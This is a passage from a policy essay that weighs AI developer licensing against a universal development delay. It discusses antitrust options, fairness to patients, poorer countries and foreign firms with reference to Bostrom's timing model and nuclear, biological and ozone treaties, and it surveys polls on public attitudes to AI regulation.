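The smallest change would be official guidance. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it, or request an advisory opinion from the FTC. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

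The procedures for getting guidance often take months, according to Just Security. A reassuring letter from the Justice Department also doesn't stop consumers or states from suing, so it would not have prevented *Buist*.

Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption instead. Lawfare suggested modelling one on the existing protection for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill earlier this year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Such a law could let companies share test results and plan pauses together, but forbid them to discuss prices or customers.

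A law allowing AI companies to negotiate a slowdown would have to say who may take part. The Frontier Model Forum, where Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already cooperate on safety, has no startups or smaller companies as members, according to Just Security. If only its members negotiated a slowdown, they could choose a limit that suited them, and their challengers would have to accept it. Congress could require open membership, published terms and a government official at every meeting. But a larger group would take longer to agree and would be worse at keeping dangerous test results secret.

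Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires frontier developers to stop when their models reach certain capability thresholds. A company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors, so it needs no waiver. The law would also bind companies that would never have joined an agreement, which would largely solve the prisoner's dilemma among American developers. Felstead doubts that Congress will act soon.

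A statute would end the legal risk, but the largest companies might keep their advantage. If Congress enacted terms that those companies had drafted, they could keep the same limits on competition, and their customers could no longer sue over those limits.

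## Whether each rule is fair, among firms and among countries

A law that binds every developer can still be unfair to a startup that can't afford to comply, a patient waiting for a cure, or a country that had no vote on it. People in this debate mean different things by fairness, and four of those meanings matter here.

The simplest standard of fairness is that the same rule applies to everyone. An equal delay meets this standard unless it exempts an army or a favoured project. Licensing meets it only in that every applicant takes the same test, since afterwards some companies may do things that others may not. A second standard is that people have a real chance to qualify, because an open test doesn't help much if they could never pass it. Under an equal delay nobody can qualify, so this second standard applies only to exemptions, such as one for medical models.

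A rule should also spread risks and benefits fairly. Licensing lets customers have new products sooner, but the owners of a few companies collect most of the profit while everybody shares the danger. A delay that works makes everybody safer but does the most harm to people who can't wait for AI's benefits. People whom a rule exposes to danger should also have a say in it. Neither licensing nor delay guarantees this, since an American licensing authority would answer to American voters and MIRI's draft treaty gives the main vetoes to the United States and China.

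### Pilots, doctors and AI companies

People who defend licences for AI developers often compare them to licences for pilots and doctors. Most people are not allowed to fly an airliner, and hardly any of them feel wronged. Anyone may train as a pilot, and the test measures skills that keep passengers alive.

The chance to become a pilot is far from equal, since training can cost $100,000 or more, but loans, scholarships and air forces help many people who couldn't otherwise pay. A frontier AI company needs billions of dollars. Investors provide that much mostly to founders who have already worked at a leading lab, and an equally gifted engineer in Dhaka has almost no chance of raising it.

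This barrier comes from the cost of training a frontier model, which would be just as high without any law, though compliance costs can raise the barrier for small firms. Few people think it unfair that they can't afford an oil refinery. But the cost of entry does weaken the comparison with pilots, whose privilege seems harmless because so many people could have become pilots. If only a dozen companies in the world can apply for a licence, the privilege has to be justified by making everyone else safer.

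Consent is a bigger difference. Airline passengers and surgical patients agree to the risks they take, but a farmer in Bolivia who has never used a chatbot would face the same danger from an engineered virus as an AI company's customers. Aircraft occasionally fall on people who never bought a ticket, but that risk is tiny, almost everyone benefits from air transport, and each country decides which aircraft may enter its airspace. No country can keep out an escaped model in the same way.

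Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because any one of 8.2 billion people could block any AI system and most power stations. A more practical standard is approval by a government answerable to the people at risk. But suppose an authority in Washington licensed three careful developers with a combined 3 percent yearly chance of a serious accident, as in the earlier example, and the accident could kill people anywhere. Only about 4.2 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so more than 95 percent of the people at risk would have had no vote in choosing the government that accepted the risk.

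Compensation can partly replace consent. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it does on the ground abroad, even if nobody was careless. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had asked for. Governments could make the same promise for AI companies they license. Compensation would help a foreign hospital if a runaway AI agent shut down its network, but the worst accidents might leave nobody alive to collect it.

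### A patient who cannot wait

Supporters of equal delay say it is fair because nobody gains a privilege, even if the leader keeps its lead. But the same delay can harm one person much more than another. Five years without progress is a nuisance for a healthy founder, while somebody with motor neurone disease will probably die in that time and may lose their only chance of a treatment.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by reducing everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing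 everyone was below 97 percent, since even a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 more years averages out to 42 years. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting may still be better, because safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's basic model implies that a person gains from waiting until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

m₀ is the person's yearly risk of death now, m₁ is their yearly risk of death after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. People with little time left have a high m₀, so they should accept more danger. The table applies the formula to four people, assuming that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk of catastrophe each year.

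| Years the person can expect to live | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 48% | none | 4 months |
| 2 | 82% | none | none |

No single launch date suits everyone. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a student should want to wait almost 13 years, while a patient with two years to live should want no delay. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

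This argument counts only people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct moral stance. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so anyone who counts those people should accept a longer delay. The patient might also gain less than the table implies. Bostrom expects treatments discovered with slightly weaker AI to need long trials and more time to spread around the world. If that is also true of treatments from a superintelligence, many will come too late for someone with two years left.

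A larger flaw in the comparison with surgery is that a surgeon operates only on a patient who has agreed to it, whereas launching superintelligence would also endanger healthy 20-year-olds, including those who had refused. Since 2018, American law has let dying patients try some unapproved drugs, which is easy to defend because the drugs endanger nobody else. A patient has a much weaker claim to a treatment that carries a 20 percent chance of killing the neighbours. But if the neighbours insist on a delay, they leave the patient to die without the patient's consent. Most people think it is worse to kill somebody than to fail to save them, but anyone who rejects that distinction will find Bostrom's argument much stronger.

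Governments can make a delay less unfair to the sick without ending it. They could exempt specialised medical AI and tax the leading companies' extra profits to fund drug research. The funding would be a form of compensation, much as governments usually pay farmers whose healthy herds they slaughter to stop foot-and-mouth disease, but it could not restore the years patients had lost.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers could then study the actual system, so each month of waiting would improve safety more than an earlier delay would, and patients would have a shorter wait for the same protection. This works only if the system is safe to keep in a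 laboratory, which advocates of an early halt doubt.

### A country that has not yet shared in the gains

In the poorest countries, only about a quarter of people use the internet. These countries are not about to train frontier models themselves, but a ban on frontier training would delay any benefits they might get from better models. Suppose one such country has one doctor for every 20,000 people. Today's models could already help its nurses diagnose illnesses, and the main obstacles are a lack of electricity, phones and software in local languages. A delay that leaves existing models in use would therefore harm the country less than it first appears.

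The details of MIRI's draft could still hurt some countries. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a training run of 10²³ operations would cost about $70,000. A government that wanted a medical model in its own languages could easily afford that, but it would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

An early launch of advanced AI is worth much less to people who will get its benefits last. Bostrom's argument about timing seems to favour poor countries, whose people have fewer years left on average even though they are younger, but he leaves open who would get the benefits. Effective drug combinations against HIV arrived in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. Seven years later, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving them, while millions needed them.

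An earlier paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), proposes that companies build AGI under government safety rules and let people and governments everywhere buy shares. If the American government owned the project instead, 95.8 percent of humanity would have no share in it. Bostrom puts the Gini coefficient of that arrangement at 0.96, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership. Open investment would thus be a little less unequal, and taxes on the companies' profits would spread the gains further. Bostrom concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, but suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

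Shares may also give their owners less of a say than they seem to. In one of Bostrom's examples, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class C shares, which founders could receive, carry 1,000. If 1 percent of the shares were Class C and the rest were Class A, the Class C holders would outvote everyone else by about ten to one. Bostrom means the figures only as an illustration and would like votes to spread widely. In the version with a single company, governments could also help it by restricting its competitors' access to chips. The company would then get a greater privilege than most licences give, in return for wider ownership. A licensing authority could instead require every licence holder to offer voting shares abroad, without granting any of them a monopoly.

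Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes that countries hold the monopoly jointly. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation through which governments ran early communications satellites. This could give citizens of many countries a say through their governments, but how much of a say would depend on the voting rules. Intelsat allocated votes by investment, and the United States began with about 61 percent of them.

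### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society's rules by what people would choose if they didn't know their place in it. By that test, someone would choose between licensing and delay without knowing whether they would be a founder, a patient, a worker or a foreigner.

If the odds match the real world's, the founder's interests hardly count, because almost nobody is a founder. The chooser has about a 96 percent chance of living outside the United States and about a 0.8 percent chance of dying in any given year. The chooser would care a great deal about whether people in other countries get the new medicines and can object to the risks. Equal competition among companies would matter mainly through its effect on prices and power. A chooser who might be a translator or an accountant would also want time to retrain or a share of the profits.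 A delay provides the time, but neither regime provides a share of the profits by itself.

Rawls thought people in this position would protect themselves against the worst outcome. That doesn't help much here, because a patient who dies waiting and a bystander killed by a runaway system both lose everything. The economist John Harsanyi thought people would instead choose the rule with the best average outcome. To do that, they would need to know how many deaths a delay would prevent and how many it would cause, so the disagreement about risk would return. If they might also be born in a later century, extinction would matter far more, and a long delay would be easier to accept.

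### Treaties with one class of member or two

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 resembles a licensing regime whose qualifying date had already passed when it opened. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its first article, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, bars them from giving such weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. The other members promised never to acquire any. In return they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and, in the Greek newspaper To Vima's summary, a promise that all parties would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

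All five still have nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but the treaty set no date for reaching zero. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, took nuclear powers to the International Court of Justice in 2014 for failing to negotiate disarmament. Three of the cases went ahead, and the court dismissed them without deciding whether the countries being sued had broken any duty.

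The treaty may still have made people safer. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. An unfair rule can be worth having if it prevents enough harm, but countries that accept a lower status in exchange for a promise should insist on a deadline and a penalty for missing it. The comparison with AI fails in two ways. An AI licensing authority could admit newcomers, which the treaty can't do. And a nuclear weapon mostly sits idle until a government decides to use it, whereas an advanced AI system might escape even a careful owner's control, so limiting AI to a few responsible states might protect people less.

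The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons for everyone, but no state that has them has joined. When its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged the remaining countries to ratify it (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). The members agreed on a joint declaration (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests, but put off creating an international trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

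An AI moratorium without the United States and China would have the same weakness, since it would bind only countries with no frontier AI development to stop. But nuclear disarmament would require nuclear powers to destroy weapons their defence already depends on, whereas a ban on superintelligence would stop countries from building something none of them relies on yet. Countries without frontier developers also have more leverage over AI than non-nuclear countries have over nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to export the machines that make advanced chips.

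The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes closest to an equal delay, because it bans the weapons for every member and the great powers joined. But it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. A uniform rule that nobody checks is unfair to the countries that obey it. Frontier AI should be easier to police than germs, since inspectors can trace the chips. But governments would find AI harder to give up, because it is already making companies rich, while they had doubts about how useful biological weapons were in war.

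The Montreal Protocol of 1987 treats countries unequally to benefit poorer ones. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs in refrigerators. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply, and rich countries paid into a fund that covered the cost of switching. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Few people think the unequal deadlines were unfair, because rich countries had caused most of the damage and could best afford to stop.

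Longer deadlines would be dangerous for AI because a single model could cause a catastrophe, wherever its developer was, whereas a few more tonnes of CFCs do only a little more damage. Montreal's fund would suit AI better, with leading countries paying for poorer ones to get access to existing models and the electricity and internet connections to run them. Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was also easier to detect than a secret training run would be, because CFCs leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that somebody was still making a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

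### A chip rule that depends on headquarters

Under an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, permission depends openly on nationality. The United States already restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could train models on the same chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). The government said it wanted to stop companies from getting round its controls this way (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

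Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main licence requirements for exporting advanced chips. The first applies when an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is roughly 760 H100s, which would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The second applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might end up in China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt from the second requirement, though the exporter must report the shipments.

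Two companies could therefore build identical data centres next to each other in Malaysia, with the same security and customers, but the one from Kuala Lumpur would have to wait for a licence to get its chips and the one from Seattle would not. The Malaysian company can at least apply. A Chinese AI developer can't improve its position by taking more care, because the rule is based on where its headquarters are, not on its safety record. About 600 million people live in the five added countries, and none of their governments had a vote. Anyone may send comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

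China's foreign ministry called U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Singapore responded more mildly, saying it does not condone companies using their ties to the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

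A serious argument for considering where a developer is headquartered is that governments can give orders to companies on their territory. A scrupulous Chinese developer might still have to hand its model to the Chinese army, and no inspection of its safety work would reveal this. But China can say the same about American companies, so the argument gives each country a reason to favour its own developers but no reason to accept the other's rule.

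The chip rule is also an imperfect guide to AI licensing, because it is meant to hold back a rival, whereas a safety licence should depend on how dangerous a system is. An authority could require every large data centre, whoever owned it, to identify its customers, report large training runs and admit inspectors. That would cover the company from Seattle too. But American officials already sort chip buyers by nationality, and in June they did the same to users of Anthropic's models, so foreign developers would have good reason to want any licensing law to require equal treatment.

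## What the public wants, and whom it trusts to build powerful AI

A government that licenses or delays AI makes other people bear a risk or wait for a benefit, so it matters what those people want. Since 2025, pollsters have often asked the public, mostly in the United States, how fast AI should advance, whether anyone should build superhuman AI, whom they trust to build it, who should decide, and, much less often, who should own it. People who agree on one question can disagree on the rest. For example, two voters may both want AI to slow down, but one would let only Anthropic and OpenAI continue and the other would let nobody.

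### How fast AI should advance

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a nationally representative panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27 percent thought the pace was about right.

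Other pollsters got similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent in February, and TechRadar reported 71 percent in a YouGov poll for The Economist. In Pew's poll, 16 percent were not sure, while 19 percent thought the pace about right and 2 percent too slow, both lower than in the AP-NORC poll. Those two polls were seven months apart, but the comparison suggests that some people who call the pace "about right" have no firm view, while the majority who think it too fast stays about the same size.

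People can think AI is moving too fast without favoring a particular remedy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, came closer to measuring support for remedies by asking a national sample of adults what AI companies in the United States should do. Given four options, 47 percent chose to slow down and 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The remaining 23 percent picked one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published twelve days earlier, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

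Even Quinnipiac's option to stop is weaker than a delay that applies equally to everyone. It covers only companies in the United States, so Chinese developers, and perhaps the American armed forces, could continue. It also ends once somebody can evaluate the systems, even if nobody has found them safe. A licensing authority with good enough tests would meet that condition.

A Fox News poll in December 2025 (1,001 registered voters, margin of error 3 points) offered a simpler choice. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A careful approach could mean almost any rule in this debate, including a licence, a moratorium or a yearly audit.

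People who want companies to slow down without stopping want something closer to the pacing Amodei supports than to licensing or a moratorium. But they haven't said how much companies should slow down. Anthropic's 14-day wait and a rule allowing one new model every five years would both count as slowing down.

### Whether to build superhuman AI at all

The most detailed survey on this question is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), commissioned by the Future of Life Institute. It polled 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that significantly outperform the best people at virtually every mental task. The description named companies that intended to build it and mentioned the enormous benefits that supporters expect and the extreme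 risks that critics warn of.

Only 16 percent of adults wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Another 64 percent opposed building it now, including 30 percent who thought nobody should ever build it and 34 percent who thought nobody should until somebody had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. The 64 percent figure strongly supports the Institute's case for a prohibition, but more than half of that group would eventually allow superhuman AI.

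That 34 percent could reasonably support either kind of rule, because the survey didn't specify whether each company would have to confirm that its own system was safe or scientists would confirm safety once for everyone.

People held these views while recognizing AI's potential benefits. In the same survey, 67 percent called solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent called the danger of losing control of it a good reason not to. More people endorsed specific benefits as reasons to build what the survey called expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals without exceeding them. For example, 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason. Even so, 57 percent wanted nobody to build expert-level AI, or wanted proof first that it could be controlled.

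People's fears also affect which rule would suit them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When made to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. Licensing can address who gets a powerful model, which matters to someone who mainly fears criminals, but someone who mainly fears the system itself has less reason to think that a careful owner would help. A delay would also keep stronger models from criminals, so the 52 percent do not necessarily favour licences.

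### Whom people trust to build it

Pollsters have rarely asked who should build powerful AI, but they have long asked whom people trust. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran an early survey in June 2018, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the public's interest. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and about half in the American military. Slightly fewer had that much confidence in technology companies as a group. Facebook ranked last, and about four in ten people had no confidence in it at all.

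By September 2026, the leaders of AI companies were trusted about as little as Facebook. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45 percent had no trust in them at all, 29 percent had "not so much" trust, 21 percent had some, and 3 percent had a lot. The two surveys used different wording and asked about different people, so comparing them can't show how far trust has fallen. But the results suggest that licensing would give privileges to people most Americans already distrust.

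Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. The figure covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, and most of those businesses will never train a frontier model.

A legislator can't infer which rule people want from their distrust of AI companies. A person who distrusts every company may want inspectors to approve each model before release, or may not want any company to get approval. Whether companies deserve the public's trust is a separate question. Quinnipiac asked about company leaders as a group, but a licensing authority would have to distinguish between companies. It would be more useful to ask about Anthropic, Google, xAI and a university laboratory separately, as Zhang and Dafoe did with the groups of their day.

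### Who should decide, and who should own it

Two surveys less than three months apart seem to conflict on the role of technology companies. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI", the technology companies developing it came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28 percent, followed by state governments with 26 percent, Congress with 24 percent and the president with 11 percent. About 1 in 10 voters wanted no regulation.

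The polls conflict mostly because they offered different options. Fox split the government into three options and listed no scientific or international bodies. The three government options together got 61 percent, more than twice the industry's share. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies the risks of advanced AI, found almost the same split in June 2026. When it asked people to choose between two kinds of safety standards, 62 percent preferred standards led by the government and 24 percent preferred standards led by companies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

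Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but many trust neither party to handle it well. In March, 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). AP-NORC found that 67 percent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. It also found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats to handle it well, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither. These results suggest little enthusiasm for letting a president decide privately which models companies may release, as happened in the summer of 2026. They are more consistent with support for an independent body. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

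People also want states to keep some power. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 50 percent of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, and 20 percent would let them do so indefinitely. Only 16 percent would bar states from regulating it at all. Anthropic's leaked draft and the Great American AI Act would both take some powers from the states, but through a federal law, which is the condition half of voters set. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of opposition to blocking state laws without replacing them than of opposition to either bill.

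Pollsters have paid much less attention to ownership. Bryson Gillette found that 65 percent of adults thought the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. In the Fox News poll, 44 percent expected AI to increase income inequality over the next five years and 20 percent expected it to reduce it. These results don't show whether people who worry about this would want the government to take a stake in AI companies, tax their profits or buy shares for every citizen, or would prefer that nobody build the technology.

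### A choice experiment in seven countries

Nearly all these polls cover only Americans, although most of the people at risk live elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They recruited at least 2,000 in each country from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. People in all seven countries tended to agree that AI needs regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa.

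Lundgren and Tallberg also wanted to know what people would give up to get the kind of regulation they liked. They used a choice experiment, in which respondents compare two invented proposals and pick one. Each proposal had three features, which a computer varied at random:

- The regulation would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
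- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each person made nine choices, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. They also rated every proposal from 1 to 7. The researchers could estimate a feature's effect by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it, even if nobody explained their choices.

Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44. They also preferred government over firms and international over national rules, but only by about 3 points each.

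These gaps look small next to ordinary poll results. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 76 percent said they prioritised safety and 12 percent innovation, a gap of 64 points. Part of the difference arises because both proposals in many of the experiment's pairs had the same objective, so it couldn't affect the choice. The survey software excluded pairs that matched on all three features. If it drew the remaining combinations equally often, the objective differed in four pairs out of seven. The overall 12-point gap would then be 12 ÷ (4/7), or 21 points, in those pairs, with the safety proposal winning about 60 to 40. The same calculation puts the other two preferences at about 5 points each.

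The rest of the difference probably comes from the tasks people were given. A direct question lets them pick safety without giving anything up. In the experiment, choosing a proposal aimed at safety could mean accepting rules written by technology firms, and people were shown a short account of AI's benefits and risks before choosing. Some people may also have clicked without reading, which would shrink every gap, and the samples came from different countries. The experiment is the better guide to how people weigh one aim against another, though the direct question is better evidence that very few Americans would put innovation first.

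The averages also conceal disagreements between countries:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
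| Britain | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

China's result on safety was in the same direction as the other countries' results, but was too weak to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in China and India may care more about economic growth from AI. They also suggest that people prefer private rules where the state is less able to govern a complicated technology, which might explain Brazil's result.

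The last column matters most for an international delay because the United States and China, which would have to lead any such agreement, are the two countries where people did not prefer international rules. That doesn't mean people there oppose them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 percent of American voters supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 percent opposed it, although a treaty with China would require more of them. Respondents in the experiment also preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for workplaces or policing, perhaps because weapons in one country threaten people in another. If they saw superintelligence as a similar threat, they might want international rules for that too.

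Political ideology had little effect on any of these preferences. People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally cared more about safety. Richer, better-educated people in professional and managerial jobs cared somewhat less about safety and had a stronger preference for government rules over company rules. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference to whether people wanted AI regulation, so winning that trust might not reduce the demand for rules.

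Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask who may build AI. The authority in their experiment writes the rules but doesn't necessarily decide which companies may proceed. A proposal for safety could be a licence, a moratorium or a speed limit.

### Standards, reviews and a temporary ban

The AI Policy Institute came closer by making voters choose between different policies for the most advanced AI. It surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The survey ended the day before the government ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users, so it doesn't capture reactions to that order.

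One policy would set mandatory safety and security standards for companies' most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from escaping human control. Another would set no such rules and make users responsible for anything illegal they did. The third, which the Institute calls "an outright ban", was a pause, because it would bar systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe.

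Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent and to the pause by 66 to 21. They preferred the pause to no regulation by 63 to 17. The Institute interprets this last result as a rejection of no rules more than a call for prohibition. That seems right, because most voters who chose the pause over no regulation must have stopped choosing it when the alternative was standards.

The survey showed the same pattern with local data centres. 57 percent wanted a ban when the alternative was a data centre without AI-specific rules, but 38 percent did when the alternative came with guardrails and job protections. A poll that offers only a ban or no action will therefore make bans look much more popular than they are.

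Support for something like a pause varies even more across surveys:

| Source | What people supported | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Barring more powerful systems until research proves them safe | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stopping until somebody can evaluate safety | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | Barring more powerful systems until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
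| Bryson Gillette | An immediate pause until safety is proven | None | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies not building AI smarter than humans until they can show control | None | 82% |

An advocate could honestly quote 82 percent and an opponent 21 percent from the same survey. At least 48 percent of the voters surveyed must have agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, and then preferred standards to a pause. These answers can be consistent, since voters may think standards would provide the control, or that systems a little more powerful than today's would still be far from smarter than humans. People also agree with a single statement more readily than they choose it over an alternative.

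Unlike a licence, standards of this kind don't require companies to get permission. The Institute also asked voters whether AI should go through a formal review, as new drugs do, or face lighter oversight, and they chose the review by 68 to 20 percent. Drug regulators can refuse approval, so this question is close to asking about a licence. But people who like drug approval may be thinking much more about safe medicines than about the few companies that can afford to develop them.

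The 66 to 21 result doesn't show that licensing would beat a pause. Voters clearly prefer a rule that lets AI continue safely, which licensing promises, but the standards in the survey didn't give anyone a special right to develop AI, and most Americans distrust the people who would hold one. Bryson Gillette's survey can't settle the question either, because it had people rate each approach separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so more than a third must have supported both.

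None of these results comes from a direct choice between licensing approved developers and delaying everyone.

### Sponsors, volunteers and low knowledge

Several of these surveys had sponsors with a stake in the answer. One sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, wants to prohibit superintelligence. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new group that Alex Bores launched after the AI industry targeted him in a congressional race he lost. Voters in both parties thought the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Few people would side with the billionaires given that choice, and those who did would not necessarily favour licences.

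Sponsorship doesn't seem to have inflated the main numbers, though. Half of the voters in the poll for Bores's group said AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than in the polls by AP-NORC, Pew and YouGov. The AI Policy Institute's survey found 78 percent support for mandatory standards, while Quinnipiac University found 86 percent support for independent standards. A sponsor has more influence over which questions get asked. A group that wants regulation has little reason to ask whether voters would let a few large companies build AI that is illegal for everyone else to build.

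How pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. AP-NORC used a panel of people its staff selected at random. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone can volunteer for, then weighted the answers to match the electorate. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, but not for volunteers who know more about computers than other people their age. The published margin of error doesn't account for this bias, which is unlikely to reverse a result like 66 to 21 but could easily reverse a close one.

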